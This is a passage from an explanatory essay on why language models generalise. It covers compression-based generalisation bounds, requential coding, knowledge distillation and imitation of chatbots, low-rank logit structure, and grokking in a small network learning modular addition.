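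The best bound was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing. This was the first proof of its kind to give a language model a bound better than guessing, but the compressed model it applied to predicted text poorly. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size. The ordinary model's bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence made the compressed model's bound worse, so the bound does depend on structure in the text. But the compressed model's writing doesn't look intelligent (one sample begins "th he the startedt at its"), so we can infer little from its bound about models whose behaviour does.

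*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtained bounds for good models by counting tokens instead of documents. It used Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but allows each token to depend on those before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens under the square root, extreme compression was unnecessary, and rounding an existing model to 2 bits per parameter was enough. Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, which writes fluent text, got a bound of 4.28 bits per token, against 14.97 for guessing. The version with 70 billion parameters got a worse bound of 6.39, because at 2 bits per parameter its code is ten times as long for the same amount of data.

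The same paper includes a direct comparison with the tables of counts that came up in connection with n-gram models. The researchers let both a table and a compressed GPT-2 use only a limited number of preceding tokens, and computed the bound for each in bits per token:

| Preceding tokens used | Table of counts | Compressed GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
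| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | not computed | 7.6 |

The table is slightly better than the network when it uses one token of context or none. With more context it has to store more counts, so its code grows faster than its predictions improve, and with four tokens its bound is worse than guessing. The network uses the extra context without a longer code. This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that a language model is compact in a way that a large table isn't.

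In another experiment, the group trained small GPT-2 models on two kinds of number sequences, one generated by short arithmetic formulas and the other drawn at random from the same numbers. As the researchers rounded the parameters more and more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the patterned ones. The counting argument predicts this result, which suggests that one network can hold both rules and memorised material, with the memorised material taking up more of the code.

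Counting tokens narrows the guarantee, though. The bound limits the model's average loss when the next token is drawn afresh for each context in the training data, but it doesn't cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on fresh draws by repeating what it saw. They also estimated the quantity in the bound for several sizes of GPT-2 and found that it tracked the models' average accuracy on other tasks, with a correlation of 97.9 per cent. This is modest support, because the comparison involves only a few models, all from one family.

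Finzi and colleagues kept the token-by-token guarantee and studied how it changes as developers scale models up in the usual way, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their inequality uses how much the loss actually varies from token to token, not only the worst possible loss. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, they estimate an excess loss of at most 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token. This guarantee is loose, since the training loss itself is only about 2.9 bits, but far from vacuous, since guessing would give a loss of about 15.6 bits.

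They computed the bound for the Pythia models, a family with public training data, and found that it tightened as the models grew. Larger models had a lower training loss, which varied less and rose less when their parameters were rounded. But the largest term in the bound depends on the number of bits of code per training token, which can't fall if bits per parameter and tokens per parameter are both fixed. To show that larger models contain less information per token, they needed a code that doesn't list the parameters.

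### Requential coding

One such code, prequential coding, already existed. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses the current model to compress the next batch of training text, both sides train on that batch, and they repeat this until the data runs out. The receiver ends up with the trained model without being sent any parameters. But the code also transmits the whole training text, so its length includes the bits needed to encode every unpredictable name and number, even those the model learned nothing from. Finzi's group subtracted an estimate of this waste, but the result is not the length of any actual code.

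Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to avoid most of the waste. It involves a student, the model whose code they want, and a teacher, a second model that trains on real text:

1. The sender and the receiver begin with identical copies of the untrained student, the same training rule and the same seed for generating random numbers.
2. The student generates a long numbered list of candidate batches of text. Because of the shared seed, both sides can generate the same list.
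3. The sender uses the teacher to pick one candidate, by a rule which ensures that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, as if the teacher had written them.
4. The sender records only the number of the pick. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.
5. They return to the second step with the improved student, while the teacher continues to learn from real text.

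The receiver finishes with exactly the same student as the sender and never needs the teacher. Recording a pick takes few bits when the student was already likely to produce it. If the student gives a text a probability of 1/16 and the teacher gives it 1/2, picking it out takes about log₂(8) = 3 bits. If the two agree, the first candidate will do. The average cost per batch is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

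KL(Q‖P) = average of log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) over texts x drawn from the teacher

where Q is the teacher's probability and P the student's. Unpredictable details cost almost nothing, since neither model can foresee them and any typical detail serves as well as another.

Nobody has sent a model this way, and doing so with large batches would be infeasible because the sender would have to search through about 2^KL candidates at each step. Qiu's group calculates the length of the code without running the search, which is valid because a generalisation bound requires only that a code of that length exists.

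For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, while good rounding methods need about 4. A model with a billion parameters then takes about a billion bits. In the earlier example with 100 million examples, the formula gave 1.9 for a code of that length, which was too large to be useful. With 20 billion tokens, it gives 0.13. For a loss that ranges over 19 bits, this would be about 2.5 bits per token, and the sharper inequality of Finzi and colleagues improves on it. For models of up to about a billion parameters, the resulting bounds are better than those from 4-bit rounding, even on the generous assumption that rounding doesn't make the model worse.

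More surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, from tens of millions of parameters to a billion, the larger ones took fewer bits to describe. In a test with single characters as tokens and a fixed amount of text, the bound fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, compared with 6.58 for random guessing. This bears on the objection that neural networks have far too much capacity for compression to explain why they generalise. Extra parameters can make the learned function easier to describe, because a larger network learns more from each batch and so needs fewer corrections from the teacher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage may come from computing power, since regenerating a larger student takes more computation, and more computation can make the code shorter.

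The code also grows when a model memorises its training data. When the group trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the best bound came after about one pass. Further passes added more to the code than they took off the loss.

Their main caveat is the same gap that Grønlund's group found in the earlier work on images. The code reproduces the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher, which was trained on real text. So the guarantee applies to a model trained by distillation. The student's loss is close to the teacher's, which makes it a far better stand-in than Lotfi's GPT-2, which produced ungrammatical text. But nobody has given a code this short for a model trained in the ordinary way.

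### What the bounds leave unexplained

Tests on held-out text show directly that language models generalise, and give a much more exact figure than a theorem does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own bounds, which they offer as evidence that compressibility is relevant to generalisation. As an explanation, the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for generalisation, which is that training finds a short and accurate model. The ordinary GPT-2 with the vacuous bound of 70.76 generalised well, at 4.35 bits, before anyone had a code short enough to prove it.

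The bounds also leave out much of what impresses people about language models, because they concern only average loss on text like the training text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model wastes 10 bits on each because it can't add. Its average loss rises by only 0.001 bits, too little to show up in any existing bound. The bounds also don't cover new kinds of puzzle, or a model's answers after reinforcement learning has changed its objective. Lotfi's group found worse bounds for the versions of LLaMA2 that Meta had adapted for conversation than for LLaMA2 itself, though people generally prefer to talk to the adapted versions.

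The theorem also does not establish what the short code contains. Kepler's laws and the stenographer's shorthand can both pass a test on new data from the same source. To establish the third step, from generalising to learning the structure behind the text, researchers have to look inside the model or test it on data unlike its training data.

The theorem also applies only if a model is compressible, and it doesn't explain why training produces compressible models. Lotfi and colleagues note that some of a network's possible parameter settings fit the training data but get new data wrong. Something steers training away from those settings. Finzi's group argues from the shape of the training curve that the information in a model grows more slowly than its data, but concedes that this "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

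### Why training might find short solutions

One reply is that random parameters often produce simple functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued for this in 2019, partly from experiments on small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The same simple functions turned up repeatedly, though there are 2^128 functions of this kind and a repeat would be almost impossible if all were equally likely. Complicated functions were extremely rare. A search that stops at the first parameters that fit the data would therefore usually stop at a simple function.

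This connects with code length through the same trick that requential coding uses. Suppose that one in 2^k random parameter settings computes a function. Two people with a shared seed can generate the same list of random settings, so one can specify the function to the other by sending the position of the first setting that computes it. That position will usually be around 2^k, which takes about k bits to write, so functions that more settings compute have shorter codes.

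There is some evidence that actual training behaves similarly. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that networks tend to learn simple regularities in their data before more complicated ones. Lotfi's first paper on language models also mentions a finding that such models favour simple number sequences even before training. But training follows one path of small adjustments and doesn't sample settings at random, so the argument from counting settings is suggestive at best.

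Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of "many settings" precise. As ε shrinks, the share of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. If d parameters all make separate contributions, λ is d/2. If two parameters affect the output only through their product, many pairs of values give the same output, and λ for the pair is 1/2 instead of 1. Networks have a lot of this redundancy, so λ can be far below half the number of parameters.

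An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it accounts for the data, ends up favouring the region of settings with the lowest value of

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

with the loss in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Take a simple solution with λ = 1,000 and a complicated one with λ = 10,000. After a billion tokens, ln n is about 20.7, so the complicated solution has to make up a difference of 9,000 × 20.7, or about 186,000 nats. Spread over a billion tokens, that is less than 0.0002 nats per token. The learner will choose the complicated solution if it is better by more than that, and the simple one otherwise. With only a million tokens, the complicated solution would need an advantage of about 0.12 nats per token. This would account both for the preference for simple solutions and for the order in which networks learn them. The weak point is again the learner. The theorem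 describes Bayesian averaging over all settings, and how closely ordinary training resembles it is an open question.

Neither reply can explain why text has a short, accurate description. The networks trained on random labels had the same architecture, training method and presumably the same bias towards simple functions, so they memorised because the data was different.

### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

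Many papers on the compression bound present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Philosophers have been more cautious, mainly because the proof works for any coding scheme. It would work just as well for a scheme that gave short codes to bizarre functions and long codes to everything people regard as simple. With such a scheme, the bound would be uninformative only because no function with a short code would fit the data.

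The common answer that the choice of scheme doesn't matter much holds only for programming languages with short translators between them. If a code is a program in some language, changing the language changes the code's length by no more than the length of a translator between the two. A translator of a few million bits adds little to a model that takes a billion. But a contrived language can require an arbitrarily long translator, and excluding such languages requires some view of which kinds of function the world is likely to contain.

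The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg accepts a limited version of the argument. He maintains that learning theory gives a reason to prefer a simpler class of hypotheses, because a simpler class comes with a better guarantee. But the guarantee is only that the chosen hypothesis will do nearly as well as the best one in the class. If the class contains no good hypothesis, its simplicity doesn't help, and judging whether it contains one requires prior knowledge. On this view, preferring simplicity is a sensible way to learn, but it doesn't show that the world is simple.

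For language models, the prior knowledge is largely in the design of the network. The coding scheme in *Requential Coding* consists of an untrained transformer and a rule for training it, so a function has a short code if a transformer can learn it with few corrections. Such a function needn't be one that a person would call simple. A vast collection of loosely related habits can have a fairly short code, and a rule that takes one line to write down can have a long one if transformers are slow to learn it.

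## Small models trained to copy large ones

Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a large teacher. It is a practical test of the second step: if compact, accurate approximations generalise, a student that closely matches a good teacher should also do well on new examples. Requential coding uses a student and a teacher to measure code length, but engineers first built students because the teachers were too expensive to run.

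In *Model compression* (2006), Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small network on the answers of an ensemble, which combines the predictions of hundreds or thousands of classifiers. Ensembles often gave the best predictions available, but they were too large for a handheld device and too slow for a search engine. The small network could match the ensemble or even beat it.

### Why a teacher's probabilities help

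Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They pointed out that a trained classifier also gives probabilities to the wrong answers, and that these show how it generalises. Given a photograph of a BMW, it might give a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", which is information that the ordinary training label, "BMW", doesn't contain.

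Suppose the teacher's raw scores for the photograph, called logits, are 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −3 for carrot. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for outcome i, and T is a number called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities:

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
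| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 | 0.000002 |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 0.757 | 0.187 | 0.056 |

At T = 1, the truck is about 400 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are so small that they hardly affect training. Swapping them would add only 0.008 bits to the student's loss on this photograph. At T = 5, the same mistake adds 0.23 bits, which is enough for training to correct it. The student therefore trains at a high temperature and runs at T = 1 afterwards.

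Hinton's group tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The large network, or teacher, misclassified 67 of them. A smaller network misclassified 146 when it trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's outputs. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of copying, because the network trained on labels alone had no protection against overfitting. But the teacher had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the smaller network that copied it gained some of the same tolerance for shifts without seeing any shifted images.

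In another run, the group removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6 per cent of them after the researchers raised its tendency to answer "3". They used the test set to choose the size of that adjustment, so the second figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the student had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, some of which look a little like a 3.

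A language model assigns probabilities to tokens. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a text in which the next word is "five". Ordinary training penalises "5" as heavily as "sausage", but a teacher model's probabilities would show that "5" is nearly right.

### Good students can be poor copies

In distillation, the student is usually thought to do well because it has learned what the teacher learned. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this by measuring the student's generalisation separately from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's.

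Researchers first distilled an image classifier into a second network of the same design, so the student could have matched its teacher perfectly. It didn't, and the differences made it more accurate than the teacher on new photographs. When the researchers added artificial images to the student's training set, it matched the teacher more closely but became less accurate.

Matching the teacher more closely did help when the teacher was an ensemble, which was much more accurate than a single network. But even with the best of many ways of varying the training images, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on only 86 per cent of new photographs. Agreement also overstates how much the student copied, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of examples. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly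 as much as its own students did.

Stanton's group found that the main obstacle was training, since students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. In one experiment, the student would have matched the teacher perfectly if it had the same parameters. It reached nearly complete agreement when its starting parameters were a mixture of three eighths teacher and five eighths random numbers, but a worse solution when a quarter or less came from the teacher.

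A student's accuracy as a copy of its teacher therefore differs from its accuracy on new data, which is what the second step is about. The guarantee that Grønlund's group proved for compressed networks requires the two networks to agree closely on new inputs, and 86 per cent agreement is far too low. Close copying therefore doesn't explain why these students generalised well. The teacher's probabilities seem to have helped partly because they were better training targets.

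Most of these experiments used images. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied the same question in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest models by about 10 per cent on average, but the students that agreed most with their teachers were not reliably the best, and on one set of arithmetic word problems they tended to do worse. Students whose written reasoning resembled the teacher's also did no better, though the measures of resemblance compared the texts rather than the logic, and two sound solutions to the same problem can look quite different.

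### A chatbot's style without its knowledge

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models. They started from models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and used up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. They had only the text of the answers because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT's probabilities.

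In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitators scored no higher than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The imitators copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the best-trained imitator did so 81 per cent of the time. Almost all the imitator's answers had an authoritative tone. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitator gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong. The raters had little time and most were not experts, so they missed errors like this.

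Here, training a small model to copy a large one failed to produce intelligence, because the copy was close to the original in the respects that people noticed and poor in the others. But the result depended on the training data. When the researchers used 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27. Gudibande's group concluded that copying a particular ability was feasible, but that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take far more varied data or a better base model.

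### Teaching a small model to reason

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it mainly by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to train open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It trained these smaller models to imitate R1's text, without reinforcement learning.

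To see whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of problems solved, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much-used chatbot model of the time, for comparison:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
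| 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

AIME is a hard American mathematics contest for school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

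The distilled 32-billion-parameter model kept most of its teacher's ability with about a twentieth of the parameters. It copied much more than a tone of voice, because a confident tone doesn't produce correct answers to competition problems. The contrast with 2023 fits what Gudibande's group found about targeted data. R1's samples contained many worked solutions, so the students could learn the steps as well as the answers. The students also started from much better base models.

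The gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models matters more for the argument. They were the same size, so both had the capacity for what the distilled model learned, but reinforcement learning alone didn't produce it. DeepSeek's early attempts to train models of 7 and 16 billion parameters this way had produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5 per cent for a distilled model of that size. Small networks can apparently learn procedures from a larger model that they have great difficulty learning through reinforcement learning alone.

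This fits poorly with the idea that limited capacity forces a model to find structure, because here the large model found the procedure and the small one only had to store it. The comparison isn't quite even, since the compute counted for the student leaves out what was used to train R1, and DeepSeek might have closed some of the gap with a longer run.

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from its own size and its teacher's. For a student of a given size, performance peaks at a certain teacher size and then falls, because the outputs of larger teachers are too hard for the student to learn from. Ramesh and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale, when a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned more from a teacher with 7 billion than from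 one with 14 billion.

These scores also don't measure how well a small model handles unfamiliar tasks, because AIME 2024 was already public when DeepSeek trained its models. R1 solved 75 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems, which came out after its training, but R1 is the large model that the small ones were trained to copy.

*VibeThinker-3B* (2026), a report by the developers of a 3-billion-parameter model, provides the best recent evidence. They place the model in the same performance band as much larger ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on newer mathematics contests and programming tests. They also report good results on LeetCode programming problems, which they describe as out-of-distribution. This is their own assessment, and the problems are only slightly unfamiliar. A new LeetCode problem is still a small programming puzzle with a checkable answer, and LiveCodeBench,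 one of their main tests, draws on LeetCode. The results make it hard to argue that strong mathematical reasoning needs hundreds of billions of parameters, but they are weak evidence that a small model can handle a new kind of task.

### Can reasoning do without facts?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed building a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades encyclopaedic knowledge for ability and looks up facts as needed. Goedecke finds the idea attractive because most of a large model's knowledge is irrelevant to any given request. For example, finding the most important email in an inbox doesn't require knowing the order of the kings of England.

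Facts are probably hard to fit into a smaller model because isolated facts, like random image labels, have no short code. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, so a million unrelated founding years take about 9 million bits. A method for long division, by contrast, takes up the same space however many sums it solves. The paper reports that the number of isolated facts a model has stored follows its parameter count closely enough to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a related limit, which implies that a model with fixed memory will recall each fact less accurately as the number of independent facts grows.

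Several results fit this division. *VibeThinker-3B* proposes that reasoning with checkable answers can fit into few parameters, while covering general knowledge takes many. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* compares MobileLLM-R1, a distilled reasoning model with 950 million parameters, with OLMo-2, a general model with 1.48 billion. The smaller model solves 15.5 per cent of AIME problems and the larger one 0.6 per cent. The article acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the smaller model was specially trained in reasoning. The comparison shows that training can matter more than size, but doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

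DeepSeek's smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, only partly fits the idea that reasoning can be compressed into a small model but knowledge can't. As one would expect from that idea, it beat GPT-4o at mathematics and did much worse on science questions. But it also solved only about half as many programming problems as GPT-4o, even though those have checkable answers, as mathematics problems do. Either programming depends on a good deal of stored knowledge, or some kinds of reasoning can be compressed much better than others.

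Reasoning also helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested models on factual questions with reasoning on and off. With it on, they could produce facts that they failed to give with it off, even after many attempts, and the weaker models benefited most. So a poor score on a factual test may partly reflect poor retrieval. However, reasoning can't retrieve a fact that a model never stored. A cognitive core would still have to know enough to recognise what to look up.

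Goedecke doubts that the two will separate completely. People learn techniques from concrete examples and gradually apply them more widely, so removing the examples might remove the technique. He also mentions Anthropic research suggesting that larger models form broader concepts. A question about dogs may activate only "dog" in a small model, but also "animal" or "pet" in a large one. If good reasoning relies on such concepts, a very small model may have no room for them.

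Karpathy expects models to get larger before they get smaller. He argues that ordinary text mixes demonstrations of thinking with masses of incidental knowledge, so a large model has to rewrite it into something a small model can learn from. The computer scientist Zico Kolter similarly explains in Quanta Magazine (2025) that recent small models succeed because large models supply them with clean training data in place of the internet's "messy stuff". If they are right, small reasoning models depend on large ones that have already learned from messy data.

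### Replies built from unrelated prompts

Researchers can also look for compactness in a model's behaviour without training a student. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, imagine a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every pairing of a possible continuation with a token that might come after it. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after reading the prompt followed by the continuation.

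The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which one can build all the others as weighted sums. This small table has rank 2:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Row C is half of row A plus half of row B. If the same rule holds in a fourth column, where A has 8 and B has 2, C must have 5. One can work this out without running the model on prompt C.

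Golowich's group computed parts of the real table for a range of open models, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. The tables were close to low rank. When they were split into components of decreasing size, the size of the i-th component fell roughly as i^−α. If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen level of error, however large the table becomes, but if α is below 1/2, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. α was about 0.54 for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 0.37 for a smaller model before any training. The low-rank pattern appeared early in pretraining, so it comes from learning and isn't guaranteed by the network's design.

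The researchers then used the pattern to write text. They expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. From then on they ran the model only on those other prompts, each followed by the reply so far. At each step they combined the resulting logits using the same weights and picked a token. This gave coherent 15-token continuations that reflected the target prompt, even when the other prompts were random jumbles of tokens.

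To find the weights, the group needed the model's logits on the target prompt itself, so the information about the target entered through the weights. This makes the result less remarkable, but it is still surprising that one set of weights keeps working as the reply grows. A prompt's effect on everything that follows can therefore be summarised, approximately, in a moderately long list of numbers.

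A model of rank d can carry everything it needs from the past in d numbers, which each new token updates by a fixed multiplication. That is a kind of compactness, but not the kind that matters for generalisation bounds, because the description of those updates can still be very large. In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same group made a rank-4,000 copy of a tiny model trained on children's stories. Written out in full, the update for a single token is a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of 16 million numbers, twice the original model's parameter count. The copy's sentences are readable but odd, such as one about a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

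The approximation also improves slowly as its rank d increases. In the follow-up's measurements on another model, the average error fell roughly as d^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The paper proves that an efficient method can learn any model of approximately low rank by querying its logits, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster.

Low rank is no sign of intelligence either, since a low-rank model can be trivial or can encode a rule that is thought to be very hard to learn. Golowich's group subtracts the average logit before measuring rank, so a model that gives every token the same probability has a rank of zero. A model of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, the puzzle of working out which digits in a string of 0s and 1s determine whether the answer is odd or even, when some of the given answers are wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method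 can learn this from examples alone.

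## A small network that learns modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1, because the count restarts after 12. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The full table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Recording each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a lookup table needs roughly 87,000 bits. The rule is far shorter and fits on one line: add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The task is also small enough for researchers to reverse-engineer a network that has learned it.

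### Late generalisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this one. They represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't use digits or numerical order. They hid part of the table and tested whether the network could fill in the blanks.

In one run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the hidden half before 100,000 steps, so anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of the hidden half right. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

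When the training set covers more of the table, training and test accuracy tend to rise together, so the network can generalise without the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler methods such as linear regression. Grokking is useful here because memorising and generalising happen at different times, so researchers can study each separately.

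### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes. Their main example was a single-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters, going by its dimensions. They trained it on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, about 3,830 of them, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, and rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000.

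The network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. An ordinary clock, on which each hour is 30 degrees, shows the method for 10 + 3:

1. Each number becomes an angle, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. For 10 the angle is 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. For 3 it is 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

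   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because 390° and 30° are the same point on the circle.
3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and that point. The answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

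On a single circle, 113 numbers would be only 3.2 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Adding 1 moves 14 places around the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. These step sizes are called frequencies. The correct answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that is close on one is usually far away on another. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

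*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general principle that a few shared waves can represent the whole table without separate entries. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that which wave frequencies a network uses depends on the random initial values of its parameters.

Wave-like patterns inside a network could be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda's group directly tested whether the network relied on them. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units (neurons) in the network's middle layer with short formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

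The group then ran similar removal tests on earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples, and the five frequencies played no part. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the trigonometric mechanism grew steadily while test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only when the memorised material faded, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, well after the rule had formed.

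### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

This network had enough room to memorise its training answers, so lack of capacity didn't force it to find a rule. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training GPT-style models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. As the researchers supplied more data, the amount the models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Nanda's network could have stored about 800,000 bits, and the answers to its training sums take up only 26,000. Even at a quarter of that rate, it could have stored the full table twice.

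The pressure came largely from weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note that a network that gets every training answer right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident. More confidence requires larger logits, and these normally require larger parameters, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism produces large logits with small parameters.

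Memorising uses more of the network's capacity as the training set grows, because each new sum needs its own adjustment. The rule uses the same amount however many sums there are, so above some critical number of examples it uses less than memorising. The network also takes longer to learn the rule, which explains the delay.

Varma's group used this account to predict that a network that has already grokked would lose the rule if it continued training on a subset of the sums below the critical size. The network already gets every sum right, but memorising so few takes smaller weights than the rule does. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from perfect to near zero, at a threshold that didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as predicted. They also trained 200 networks on sets just above the critical size, and at least six settled at middling accuracy, with both mechanisms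 contributing to the output. They knew of no earlier report of either effect, so these results are better evidence for the account than a fit to known curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, still cites this explanation.

This explanation is incomplete, because the division run in *Grokking* generalised without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a weaker bias in the same direction as weight decay, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker.

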